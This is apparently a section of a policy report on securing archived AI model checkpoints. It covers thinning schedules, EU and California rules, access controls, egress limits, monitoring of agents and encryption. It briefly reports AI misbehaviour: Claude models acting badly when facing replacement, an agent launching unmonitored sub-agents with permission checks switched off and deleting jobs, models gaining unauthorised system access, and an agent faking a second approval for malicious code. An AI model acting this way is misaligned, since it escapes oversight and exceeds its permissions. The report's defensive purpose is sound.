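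The training recipe can't exactly recreate a missing checkpoint, because training is not fully deterministic. Thousands of chips may add the same numbers in a slightly different order, which changes the rounding, and the small differences grow. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), nobody can reconstruct a checkpoint's history afterwards, so the record from the time of training is the only authoritative account. Repeating the imaginary run used earlier would cost about $1.7 billion, including post-training, and would produce a similar model with different weights. Its hash would also be completely different, so comparing hashes would not show how similar the two models were.

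Test results are more useful, but they cover only what somebody chose to test at the time. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI trained models on data containing different amounts of incorrect material. With 5% incorrect data, the models scored 0% on the misalignment tests, but a pattern of internal activity linked to misalignment was already present. Someone who had kept only the scores would have missed this pattern.

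*DANGERLENS* (2026) compared two aligned checkpoints that both refused almost all harmful requests. Only one had previously undergone harmful training, and the two differed internally and in how they responded to a later round of that training. If only their refusal scores had been archived, the two models would have looked nearly identical.

Some audits also need an older checkpoint for comparison. The TRACE method, from *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), measures how a model's weights have changed since a trusted base checkpoint and scores how closely the change resembles the effect of training a model to comply with harmful requests. TRACE does not need the model's answers or its training data, but a developer that has deleted the base checkpoint cannot use it. In one test, it ranked a harmfully trained checkpoint above a matched harmless one about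 99% of the time.

These methods come from experiments where the researchers controlled the training, and they may work less well on a frontier model. But they could all be applied to weights saved years earlier, which is the best argument for keeping the weights and not just a written record.

Weights alone are incomplete evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) warns that a preserved model may not repeat what it did in an incident, because its answers vary between runs. The documents and memory the system used may also have changed. An operator should therefore store the settings, system prompt and connected data with any checkpoint involved in an incident, and investigators should run the checkpoint many times.

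### Deleting a helpful-only model and remaking it later

Helpful-only models are the best candidates for deletion, because the developer can make another by training a checkpoint it already has. The computing should cost the developer about as little as it costs a thief to remove a model's refusals. The bigger drawbacks are a delay of some days and the staff time needed to test the new version.

Deleting the helpful-only model therefore offers little protection against outside thieves. It mainly protects against insiders, because an employee can no longer simply start up an unrestricted model. But the training data and scripts for remaking the model become sensitive, because anyone who can run them on a stored checkpoint can produce it again. The developer should restrict them as tightly as the model itself.

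A developer that deletes a helpful-only model and later remakes it mainly loses exact reproducibility. Two helpful-only versions made from the same recipe may differ in their leftover refusals and other faults. Suppose the original scored 62% on a biology test and the remade one scores 55%. Without the original, the developer can't tell whether the difference comes from a better test procedure, the remaking or chance.

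A developer can reduce this problem by remaking the model once before deleting the original. If the two versions get similar results on the dangerous-capability tests and refuse about as often, deletion is reasonable. The developer should record the remaining differences. The developer should keep the original if the remake is noticeably different, or if a release decision or published score depended on the original and someone may still dispute that decision or score.

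### Rules in the EU and California

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains the most relevant public rules on how long to protect stored weights. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. The Code dates from July 2025 and is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list.

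Under Commitment 6 of the Code, a developer must protect a model against theft and unauthorised access until it publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. There is no time limit, so retiring a model does not end the obligation. The developer may introduce the protective measures in stages as the model becomes more capable. This allows lighter protection for early checkpoints, though the developer must also consider the capabilities it expects the model to gain. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

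The Code's definition of "model" covers the most dangerous part of an archive. It generally includes every version that contributes to the systemic risk, and expressly includes versions of the most advanced models with few or no safeguards. A helpful-only version of a flagship model is therefore covered even if the developer never releases it. Half-trained checkpoints aren't listed, but an operator should assume that they are covered too, because the list is only a minimum and the Code applies to the whole life of a model, including development.

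The exemption applies to each version of a model separately, so a developer can claim it for a weak early checkpoint while still protecting the finished model from the same run. To qualify, a checkpoint must be less capable than some downloadable model, not just equally capable. If a developer publishes the safety-trained version of a model and keeps an equally capable helpful-only version private, the private version is not exempt on a strict reading, unless some other downloadable model is better.

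The Code also affects whether to delete a helpful-only model. While a model is on the market, the Code generally requires its developer to give some independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as the helpful-only model version, if it exists" (Samwald et al.). This wording suggests that a developer doesn't have to create or keep a helpful-only version. But without one, it would have to give the evaluators another version, which might tell them less. It is simpler to keep at least one helpful-only version until the developer withdraws the model.

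California's SB 53 is much less specific. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish a framework describing their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards, and stealing weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

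### Objections to a capability threshold

The EU exemption exists because a thief gains little from stealing a model weaker than one anyone can download. The stolen model may still be dangerous, but the theft adds little to the existing danger. Critics can object to this argument on several grounds.

If a developer relaxes protection on an old checkpoint because a downloadable model outperforms it, people may later find ways to get more out of the checkpoint. Someone who had judged the GPT-4o base model by its abilities in 2024, for example, would have badly underestimated what OpenAI reportedly went on to build from it. New training methods usually improve the downloadable model too, so it should normally stay ahead, but only if the original comparison was fair. An unfinished base model may have much more room for improvement than a downloadable model that has already had extensive reinforcement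 learning. The developer should therefore compare base models with base models, or give both models the same further training first. It should also require the downloadable model to have a clear lead, because it can restore stronger protection after a new discovery but can't recover a checkpoint that someone has already stolen.

Developers also rarely test intermediate checkpoints thoroughly, but they don't need to run every test on all 200. The Code already calls for lighter tests at chosen points during development, such as after a certain amount of computing. The developer can measure the loss of every checkpoint and run the dangerous-capability tests on perhaps 15. Each untested checkpoint then gets the higher of its two tested neighbours' ratings, since some skills decline during training while others improve. An unrated checkpoint should go into the strongest tier by default.

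Developers also have an incentive to cheat, because weaker protection is cheaper and more convenient. The Code does not specify which tests to use for the exemption. A developer could choose a test on which its checkpoint does badly, make little effort to bring out its abilities, or compare it with one downloadable model in biology and another in hacking. A fair rule would require a single downloadable model to outperform the checkpoint in every dangerous field, on tests the developer chose before seeing the scores. An outside reviewer should repeat some of those tests. Signatories to the Code must keep track of key decisions about risk and be able to show them to the EU's AI Office, so a reviewer can ask for the reasons behind each exemption.

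Even an honest comparison of capabilities can leave out other dangers. An old checkpoint may contain private text that the developer has removed from later models, or help an attacker find weaknesses in the current model. It may also be much easier to run than the downloadable model. A checkpoint that scores lower but runs on a home computer could still be useful to someone without a computing cluster. Capability is the best main criterion, but the operator should check for these exceptions before weakening a checkpoint's protection.

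### Promises to preserve models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models, the wishes of users, the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences, and the bad behavior of some Claude models in tests where they faced replacement. Anthropic has since described an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights, and said that it would try to preserve its models' weights even if the company ceased to exist.

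The promise makes a temporary security problem permanent. If a vault has a 0.1% chance of theft each year, the chance of at least one theft over 30 years is 3.0%. With a 1% annual chance, it is 26%. Under the EU Code, Anthropic would have to protect each of these models until it publishes the weights or a better model becomes available for download. This requirement will probably end for most of them within a few years. Claude Opus 3, for example, dates from March 2024, and open-weight models have almost certainly overtaken it.

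Retired models may still be online. Anthropic retired Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying subscribers, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The weights must therefore still be on servers that handle customer requests, so an offline archive copy adds little to the risk.

Another difficulty is who would look after the weights if Anthropic closed. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggested arranging for others to take over any weights that were not yet safe to release. The successor would need security as good as Anthropic's, and a bankrupt company would struggle to arrange that. A developer that promises to preserve its weights should choose the successor in advance and check its security regularly.

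Anthropic's promise to keep models doesn't cover intermediate checkpoints or helpful-only models used briefly for testing, so the company can still thin out most of its archive. The promise does cover models that Anthropic uses heavily but doesn't release, so during a pause in releases it may have to keep some powerful models that nobody outside the company has used.

### A schedule for 200 checkpoints

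The schedule below is for the imaginary trillion-weight model from the earlier rating sheet. It uses three tiers of protection, each with its own storage system and keys. Tier 1 has the strongest protection the developer can maintain, ideally SL4. Tier 2 has SL3 and tier 3 has SL2.

| Part of the run | Saved | Kept | Starting tier | When to thin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 80% of pretraining | 112 | 14 (one in 8) | 3 | 3 months after release |
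| Last 20% of pretraining | 28 | 7 (one in 4) | 2 | 3 months after release |
| Midtraining, including the finished base model | 10 | 5 (one in 2) | 2 | 1 year after release |
| First half of post-training | 20 | 10 (one in 2) | 2 | 2 years after release |
| Second half of post-training | 20 | 20 | 1 | Never routinely |
| Refusal training and the released model | 6 | 6 | 1 | Never routinely |
| Helpful-only models | 4 | 2 (those behind published scores) | 1 | After a successful remake |
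| Total | 200 | 64 | | |

The developer ends up with 64 checkpoints, or 128 TB of weights instead of 400 TB. It can keep the optimizer's stored values for only four of them, as starting points for re-running parts of the training, which adds 48 TB. The 14 checkpoints from the first 80% of pretraining should be closer together at the start, where capability grows fastest. The developer waits a long time before thinning the post-training checkpoints because auditors may think of new questions late, as they did with o3.

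The finished base model belongs in tier 2 only because post-training is so expensive for this developer. If post-training cost as little as DeepSeek reported for V3, all 22 checkpoints in tier 2 would belong in tier 1. The 14 early checkpoints can start in tier 3 only if they pass the downgrading test below. Otherwise, they go into tier 2. If the run includes unlearning, the last pre-unlearning checkpoint goes into tier 1 and stays in the archive for as long as auditors need it.

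The developer should review the tiers every six months. The Code requires signatories to update the risk reports for their most capable models about that often, so the developer can use the same test results for both. It should also review the tiers immediately after certain events, such as a break-in, a new technique that greatly improves old models, or a new set of variants made from an archived checkpoint.

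When open-weight models catch up, a checkpoint can move down to tier 3 if it meets all of these conditions:

- A single downloadable model beats it by at least 10 percentage points on the chosen test in every dangerous field, after equal efforts to bring out the abilities of both.
- That model has been available for at least six months and isn't much harder to run.
- The checkpoint has no dangerous knowledge or private data that the developer removed from later versions, and wouldn't help anyone attack a model still in use.
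- Someone outside the team that wants easier access has approved the move.

The 10-point margin allows for chance and later improvements. On a test with 400 questions, two models that score around 45% can differ by up to about 7 points by chance. Suppose the finished base model scores 31% in hacking and 44% in biology, and the best downloadable base model scores 47% and 49%. The downloadable model leads by 16 points in hacking but only 5 in biology, so the checkpoint stays in tier 2. If a newer downloadable model scores 52% and 58%, it leads by 21 and 14 points, and the checkpoint can move down once that model has been available for six months.

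Before deleting any checkpoint, the operator should record its hash, loss, test scores, place in the training run and the data filters that applied to it. The EU Code requires signatories to keep certain documents about a model, including its evaluations, for at least 10 years after they put it on the market, and the operator could keep its checkpoint records for the same period. The operator should also suspend all scheduled deletions from a run while anyone is investigating an incident involving a model from that run, because the investigators may not know at first which checkpoints they will need.

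## Controlling who and what can reach the files

The schedule in the previous section leaves the developer with 64 checkpoints in three tiers of protection. Each tier needs rules about who may open its files, what they may do with them and how much data may leave. The order in which an operator sets up these controls matters because a cap on outgoing data, for example, doesn't protect a file that a researcher already has on a laptop.

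The main guides are RAND's security levels and the EU Code, whose Appendix 4 lists security measures for signatories. RAND relied heavily on interviews with 32 experts, only two of whom specialised in insider threats. Its levels are therefore based more on informed professional judgement than on a record of which defences have worked.

### Finding every copy and moving it to one place

An operator starts with a register of every stored copy of every checkpoint, including backups and temporary working copies. Each entry gives the device, its location, the tier, the person responsible and a date for deletion or review. Point 1 of the Code's Appendix 4.2 calls for a secure internal register of this kind. The register prevents copies from being forgotten, and maintaining it takes researchers almost no effort if the training software adds entries automatically.

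The register has failed if it misses a copy, so the operator has to search for unlisted copies, for instance by scanning all of the company's storage once a month. A search for known hashes finds exact copies but misses compressed or converted ones, so the scan should also report any unexplained group of files larger than, say, 100 GB. If the scan finds nothing for several months, a colleague should hide a harmless test file to check that it works. Few people should be able to read the register, since it would show a thief where every copy is.

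The next step is to move the files to a central store on dedicated machines that run only storage, login and monitoring software. A flaw in the machine-learning software on a research server then gives an intruder no direct way into the archive. Centralised storage is one of RAND's measures from SL2 upwards. Point 2 of Appendix 4.2 adds access management on every device that holds weights, with an alert when anyone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage. Network limits don't stop someone who can plug a portable drive into the store. Under Point 6, only people who need to be in a data centre should get in, and the company should regularly inspect it for strangers and unknown devices.

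Researchers can't run models on the storage machines, so they must copy a checkpoint to machines with fast chips. Copying 2 TB over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes, much less than the hours or days they may wait for permission. The warning signs are working copies kept past their deletion dates, and any program, account or connection on the storage machines that isn't on the approved list.

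### Permissions that expire

Everyone who can open the store should have an account in their own name, with permission to open only particular checkpoints, and only until a set date. This prevents people from sharing logins or using old permissions that nobody cancelled. Under Appendix 4.3 of the Code, signatories authorise only the people and software that need access, require more than a password to log in, and review that access at least every six months.

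If ten researchers can read the most dangerous files all year, there are 3,650 person-days on which a stolen login would open the archive. Temporary permissions would reduce that total to 240, or about 7%, if each researcher needs the files only two days a month. They mostly protect against outsiders who steal a login, because an employee who plans a theft can wait for a legitimate reason to request access.

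Short-lived permissions can interrupt long jobs. For example, a three-week analysis would stop if its permission expired after eight hours. The operator can solve this by giving the job its own permission, which covers one checkpoint and ends when the job does. If permissions have gone unused for a month, or belong to people who have changed teams, the system for expiring permissions isn't working.

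### Approval by a second person

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company handles requests for weights. An employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Neither a thief who has taken over one account nor a single dishonest employee can open the files alone.

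The benefit depends on how often approvers refuse bad requests. In the earlier example of ten employees who each had a 2% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak was 18%. If approvers stop 80% of the bad requests, it falls to 3.9%, but if they stop only 10%, it is still 16.6%.

Anthropic's experience with a similar check suggests that approvers get careless. Its employees review many of the commands that Claude Code, its programming agent, tries to run. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), this review appears weak even against simple attempts to disguise a command, probably because nearly everything that employees review is harmless. Requests for archived weights are much rarer, so approvers have more time for each. Even so, the operator should occasionally test approvers with a request they ought to refuse. A year without refusals, or a series of approvals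 each given within seconds, suggests that approvers aren't checking the requests.

Researchers lose time while they wait for approval, so the developer needs enough approvers to cover evenings and weekends. An approver should understand the project well enough to question a request, and should not work for the person making it.

### Working on a model without reading its weights

A hardened interface accepts a limited set of instructions, such as running a test on a checkpoint or training it on supplied examples, and returns text or scores. The researcher never receives the weights. An audit like o3's could do all of its retraining this way. RAND includes such interfaces at SL3 and points out that most uses of a model don't require free access to the full weights.

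The drawback is that researchers can do only what the engineers have planned for. Anyone with a new idea has to wait while engineers write the function and the security team reviews it. Some people will still need direct access, and under Appendix 4.3, signatories should keep this group small.

An interface that runs any code a researcher supplies offers little protection, because the code can read the weights and disguise them as test results. Narrow functions can leak weights too. If a function returns 1,000 weights at a time, a script could collect a whole trillion-weight model by calling it a billion times. Signs of such leaks are outputs much larger than the task needs and long series of requests for neighbouring parts of the model. Because of these risks, Appendix 4.3 also calls for security reviews of the interface software and suggests limiting its output rate.

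### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit makes use of the fact that weights are much larger than most things a researcher needs to take out. The time it takes to send a checkpoint over the network is

days = file size ÷ (daily limit per site × number of sites)

If a site limits outbound transfers to 10 GB a day, a thief needs 200 days to copy out a 2 TB checkpoint. Compressing the weights from 16 bits each to four, usually with only a small loss of quality, reduces the file to 500 GB and the time to 50 days. If four sites hold the checkpoint and each has its own limit, the thief can send a different quarter of the compressed file from each site and have all of it in 12.5 days.

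The developer must therefore apply the limit to the whole archive. If the four sites share a limit of 10 GB a day, copying out the compressed file takes 50 days, however the thief divides it. The limit must cover every route out, including backup connections and the research clusters that hold working copies.

A fifty-day delay helps only if someone notices the theft in that time. The SolarWinds hackers went undetected for about 14 months. Stealing a compressed checkpoint would take that long only if the limit on data leaving the whole archive were below 1.2 GB a day. A system that serves customers could hardly work under such a limit, but an archive could, since 1 GB is enough for about a billion characters of test results.

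A limit on how much data can leave the protected system would most affect researchers who study a model's internal activity. In a model with 80 layers and 8,000 values per layer, a full recording of that activity at two bytes per value takes 1.28 MB per token, so 1 GB covers only about 600 words of text. They would have to analyse their recordings inside the system and take out only the results.

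Exemptions are the most likely weakness in a limit on outbound data. Moving the archive to a new data centre, for example, requires an exemption to send hundreds of terabytes, and a thief could hide a copy in that traffic. Each exemption should require approval from two people and specify the files and the destination. Staff should also investigate traffic that stays just under the limit day after day.

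Anthropic called its egress limits preliminary in 2025 and did not publish their size. When it announced the new protections, it said it expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make stealing weights undetected very difficult. Setting them up had also forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

### Logs, decoys and attack tests

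Logging helps the operator notice a theft sooner, though it doesn't prevent one. People open archived checkpoints so rarely that the operator can record every request, copy and change of permission, and have someone read the record each day. The only drawback for researchers is that they lose some privacy. The logs belong on a separate system, where the archive's administrators can't delete them.

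A log that has stopped recording can look the same as one from a day without incidents. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's second risk report, a setting for outside data workers switched off Anthropic's filters against biological misuse for nearly a year, along with the record of what the filters would have caught. The setting affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. An archive operator can guard against unnoticed logging failures by triggering a known alert every week and checking that it arrives.

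Decoy files give a much clearer warning than ordinary logs, because nobody has a good reason to open them. In 2024, Anthropic planned to include fake model weights among its traps, according to its public policy history (Anthropic, 2026). A convincing decoy has a plausible name and the right size and format, but contains meaningless numbers. If two real helpful-only models are stored beside two decoys, a thief who picks one of the four at random has a 50% chance of setting off the alarm. Even without an alarm, the thief could spend 50 days sending out a worthless file.

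A researcher may open a decoy by mistake, so the staff catalogue should leave decoys out. A skilled thief may avoid decoys by stealing the catalogue first or testing a small part of each file, so an untouched decoy is only weak evidence that no theft has occurred.

Attack tests by outsiders show whether all these controls work together. Anthropic's 2024 plans included simulating attacks by insiders and through suppliers. For an archive, the testers could start with an ordinary research account and try to steal a decoy from the most protected tier. The most important measurement is how long the security team takes to notice. If the team needs 60 days and an attacker can copy out a compressed checkpoint in 50, the controls have failed, even if the testers made slow progress. The tests require money and staff time, and they are worth little if the developer warns its security team or puts the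 weakest systems off limits.

### Stricter rules for more dangerous tiers

A developer can use the same controls throughout the archive and tighten them for each tier. The numbers below are examples, not RAND's:

| Control | Tier 3 (SL2) | Tier 2 (SL3) | Tier 1 (SL4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to whole files | Named researchers | At most ten people | Two custodians acting together, in emergencies |
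| Length of a permission | 30 days | 8 hours | One approved job |
| Second approver | For bulk copies | For all direct access | For every job |
| Share of a 10 GB daily limit | 7 GB | 2 GB | 1 GB |
| Attacker in outside tests | Professional hacker | Criminal group or dishonest employee | Intelligence agency with inside help |

Copying out a compressed tier 1 checkpoint at 1 GB a day would take 500 days. But a thief who could move it between tiers and use the full 10 GB daily allowance would need only 50 days, so an operator should plan for the shorter time.

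The last column is the hardest to achieve. An approval system that stops one dishonest employee may fail against an agency that has recruited two, or that knows of a flaw in the approval software. A developer should not describe a tier as SL4 just because it has bought the right equipment.

### What Anthropic says it runs

Anthropic has described its protections for weights in unusual detail. In 2025 it reported more than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks. The weight-security appendix of Anthropic's February 2026 report lists ten notable measures. Besides egress limits and two-person approval, they include:

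- software blocks that keep employees' devices from running unapproved programs
- cloud rules that prevent anyone from saving weights outside the protected area
- a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts
- rejection of sensitive commands from unapproved network locations, even if the sender has a valid login.

The last of these would make a stolen login much less useful to someone outside the company. The ten measures cover most of the controls above, but a list can't show how well they work. In 2025 the company was still trying to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways of bypassing them. According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists ten controls and blacks out caveats on six, without identifying which six. It is reasonable to hide weaknesses from attackers, but an outside reviewer would need to see those caveats before relying on the list.

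The appendix limits the claim to most attackers who don't work for a state. Attacks by states using new techniques remain out of scope, because stopping them would take more investment in security than Anthropic has made. According to ai.rud.is, the company added in August that no leading developer could stop such attacks and that theft was becoming harder to prevent. New computing sites differ in how secure they are, and attackers are improving faster than defences. The company also expects its other safeguards to make stealing the weights more attractive, because they make it harder to misuse a model through the normal service.

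### The dispute over insiders

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) security standard was meant to stop. ASL-3 is the company's own set of protections for its more dangerous models. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders. The company first applied the standard to a model later that month.

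The policy defines a sophisticated insider by access, not skill, as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Only insiders with neither kind of access stayed within the standard's scope. In an archive, the excluded group would include the operator, the researchers who use the files and probably the people who approve requests. Two-person approval still makes theft harder for them, but stopping them was no longer part of the standard.

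Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, criticised the standard over Anthropic's use of cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run machines that hold Anthropic's model weights, and Anthropic had promised under the standard to protect the weights from corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that Anthropic wasn't keeping this promise, because a senior executive at one of these companies could give such a team physical access to the machines. He thought this unlikely, estimating about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

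Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, and later pointed to the May change. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the policy didn't cover the threat Habryka described. Karnofsky was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and thought security against most opportunistic attackers was enough for models at that level. Habryka answered that hardly anyone would call another company's staff "insiders", and estimated that this reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies were authorised to access the weights, but had understood the category to mean people with that authorisation and didn't know why the policy used broader wording.

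Karnofsky's argument is reasonable for a small terrorist group, which is unlikely to have a helper inside. It is much weaker for a rival company or a state, because bribing or placing someone with access is one of the obvious ways for them to steal a model. Habryka's point about the wording is also hard to dismiss if a senior member of Anthropic's staff had read the definition differently. An archive operator can avoid the problem by listing everyone who can reach the machines, physically or over the network, whoever employs them, and then stating which of them the controls are supposed to stop.

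Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but its risk reports from February and August still exclude sophisticated insiders from their scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets a much higher standard for a future in which AI can do the work of the company's researchers. Developers should then have security at roughly SL4, and even malicious employees with the highest access, up to the chief executive, should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The standard is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting it alone. It promises to delay development if necessary to make a strong case for safety, but only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

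Anthropic's own plans are more modest. In its October 2026 roadmap, the company aims to keep central records of all critical development work by January 1, 2027, and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. By July 1, 2027, it wants to complete most of a long list of security improvements. It has also built a prototype for running its work on isolated networks, though without matching physical security. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate its research as early as the start of 2027, so the July deadline may be several months too late.

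The EU Code covers insiders with access. Appendix 4.4 calls for background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or might reasonably gain that ability, and for training in recognising insider threats. A signatory such as Anthropic therefore has to take some precautions against the insiders its own standard excludes. But a background check only covers a person's past, so it would probably miss an employee whose blackmail begins a year later.

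### Why AI agents need their own permissions

An AI agent inside a company opens files, runs commands and starts jobs, much as an employee does. Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If an agent runs under the account of the person who started it, it can open everything that person can. For example, if a researcher with permission to read a helpful-only model asks such an agent to tidy up a test script, the agent can read the model too.

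*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and ai.rud.is both describe an incident at Anthropic from the August report. An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents, also unmonitored, with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added blocks that would very likely have prevented the bypass, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of such clusters.

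Monitoring can't replace narrow permissions. In February, another AI model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that agents made for over 90% of Anthropic's employees. It raised about 10,000 alarms a week, and after automatic filtering a researcher read about 20 transcripts. By August, the company checked 25% of potentially consequential actions by its most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other traffic in which models used tools. If a monitor checks a random share *s* of actions, its chance of checking at least one of *n* harmful actions is

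1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If 0.2% of actions were checked, there would be an 18% chance that at least one action in a 100-action theft was checked, and the monitor would still have to recognise the problem. Mowshowitz notes that in two cases the automatic filter greatly reduced false alarms but also discarded most of the real problems.

Isolation also fails at times. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in another company's test environment connected them to the internet. Appendix 4.4 of the EU Code treats models as possible insiders and calls for sandboxes, which are closed environments for running them. An operator should use sandboxes but also make sure that an agent that gets out of one has no login to the archive.

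Each AI agent needs its own account, with fewer permissions than the person who started it. An agent that runs biology tests on one checkpoint should be able to call the test function for that checkpoint until the tests end. It should not be able to read the weights, open other checkpoints or give another agent wider permissions. If the agent starts 50 helpers, each needs a separate identity so that logged actions can be traced to the helper that took them, but all 50 should share one limit on outbound data. If each helper could send 1 GB a day, together they could send out a 500 GB compressed checkpoint in 10 days.

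Agents should never approve requests for weights. ai.rud.is reports that in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent submitted malicious code to a software project and used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. Both approvals for archive access should therefore come from people, using physical keys that no agent can operate. Giving agents separate accounts makes more work for engineers, who may be tempted to let an agent use their login. The operator can check the logs for signs of this, such as an employee's account running hundreds of commands a minute or staying busy all night.

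## Encrypting stored checkpoints and destroying them

Access controls don't stop someone who pulls a disk out of a storage machine or finds an old backup, because neither requires a login. Encryption protects against both by scrambling the weights so that nobody can use them without a key, a random number 32 bytes long. The 64 checkpoints in the thinned archive take up 128 TB, while their keys take up about 2 kilobytes and are much easier to guard. An operator can also destroy a checkpoint within seconds by destroying its key, but losing the key by accident destroys the checkpoint too.

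### How the keys fit together

A well-designed archive has two layers of keys. Each checkpoint has its own data key, which encrypts the file. A key-encryption key then encrypts the data keys, which engineers call "wrapping" them. The key-encryption key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and calculates with them. Saving a checkpoint takes four steps:

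1. The HSM generates a random data key and sends it to the saving program, along with a wrapped copy.
2. The program encrypts the weights with the data key, usually with AES-256, a standard cipher.
3. The program stores the encrypted file and the wrapped key.
4. The program erases the unwrapped data key from its memory.

To open the checkpoint later, a program sends the wrapped key back to the HSM. If the request has the right permission, the HSM unwraps the key and returns it.

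If each checkpoint has its own data key, a leaked data key exposes only that checkpoint. Replacing the key-encryption key is easy because the HSM only has to rewrap 64 small data keys, whereas re-encrypting all 128 TB would take over 28 hours at 10 gigabits per second. Rewrapping doesn't help, though, if a thief already has an encrypted checkpoint and its unwrapped data key.

Barker and Barker (2025), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, describe hardware security modules (HSMs) that can erase their keys when sensors detect changes in voltage or temperature that might indicate tampering. Their text is a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Encryption Consulting's *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?*, the 2020 edition is the one to follow until NIST completes the revision.

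Many ordinary computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which holds keys for that one machine. TPMs vary widely in quality. Barker and Barker write that a dedicated TPM chip may reach level 2 or 3 of NIST's four security levels for cryptographic devices, while a TPM simulated in software is no safer than any other program. If a developer says it keeps its keys in a TPM, a reviewer should ask which kind.

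### What encryption stops

Cloud storage services often encrypt their disks automatically, but they also decrypt the files automatically for anyone with a valid login or access token. This is much weaker than encryption with keys that the developer controls separately:

| Threat | Automatic encryption by the storage service | Encryption with the developer's own keys |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a disk | Stops it | Stops it |
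| A wrong setting makes a storage bucket (an online folder) public | Usually no help | Stops it |
| A curious cloud employee reads stored files | Little help | Stops it if the cloud company can't use the keys |
| A thief takes over an account that may open the checkpoint | No help | No help |
| A thief copies the weights from memory while a program is using them | No help | No help |

Automatic encryption would not have protected the files in Microsoft's 38 TB exposure, because the storage service would have decrypted them for anyone who used the access token. If Microsoft had encrypted the backups with separate keys before uploading them, someone with the token could have downloaded only encrypted data.

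Cloud customers can keep different degrees of control over their encryption keys. With "bring your own key", the developer generates the key but gives it to the cloud company to store. With "hold your own key", the developer keeps the key and uploads only encrypted data. "Hold your own key" suits an archive better because the cloud company can't open the files even if a court or a dishonest manager orders its staff to. But the protection ends once the developer decrypts a checkpoint on the cloud company's machines.

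Encryption doesn't stop a thief with an authorised account, because the hardware security module (HSM) can't distinguish the thief from the account's owner. Expiring permissions and approval by a second person are therefore still necessary.

### Protecting weights while a program uses them

Under points 3 to 5 of the EU Code's Appendix 4.2, signatories should encrypt unreleased weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys on a TPM. They should decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. They should also use confidential computing "as appropriate", which gives them some discretion over when to use it. A developer that keeps its keys in an HSM instead of a TPM should record why the HSM protects them at least as well.

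The rule about non-persistent memory is easy to break by accident. When a machine runs short of memory, its operating system may move some of the contents to disk, and a program that crashes may save its memory to a file for debugging. Either can leave unencrypted weights on a disk long after the job ends. The operator should turn off both functions on machines that open checkpoints, or make them write only to encrypted disks.

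Confidential computing protects the weights while they are in memory. The processor sets up a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts that area's memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. Before the HSM releases a data key, the processor has to identify the program running there by signing a hash of it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The HSM sends the data key only if the hash belongs to an approved program.

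This proof, called attestation, identifies a program but doesn't establish that the program is safe. If an approved testing program has a flaw that lets users read out weights, running it inside the protected area doesn't remove the flaw. The developer also has to protect every chip that holds part of the model and the connections between them. A 2 TB model needs at least 11 chips with 192 GB of memory each. Older chips may not support this protection, and the extra encryption can slow the work.

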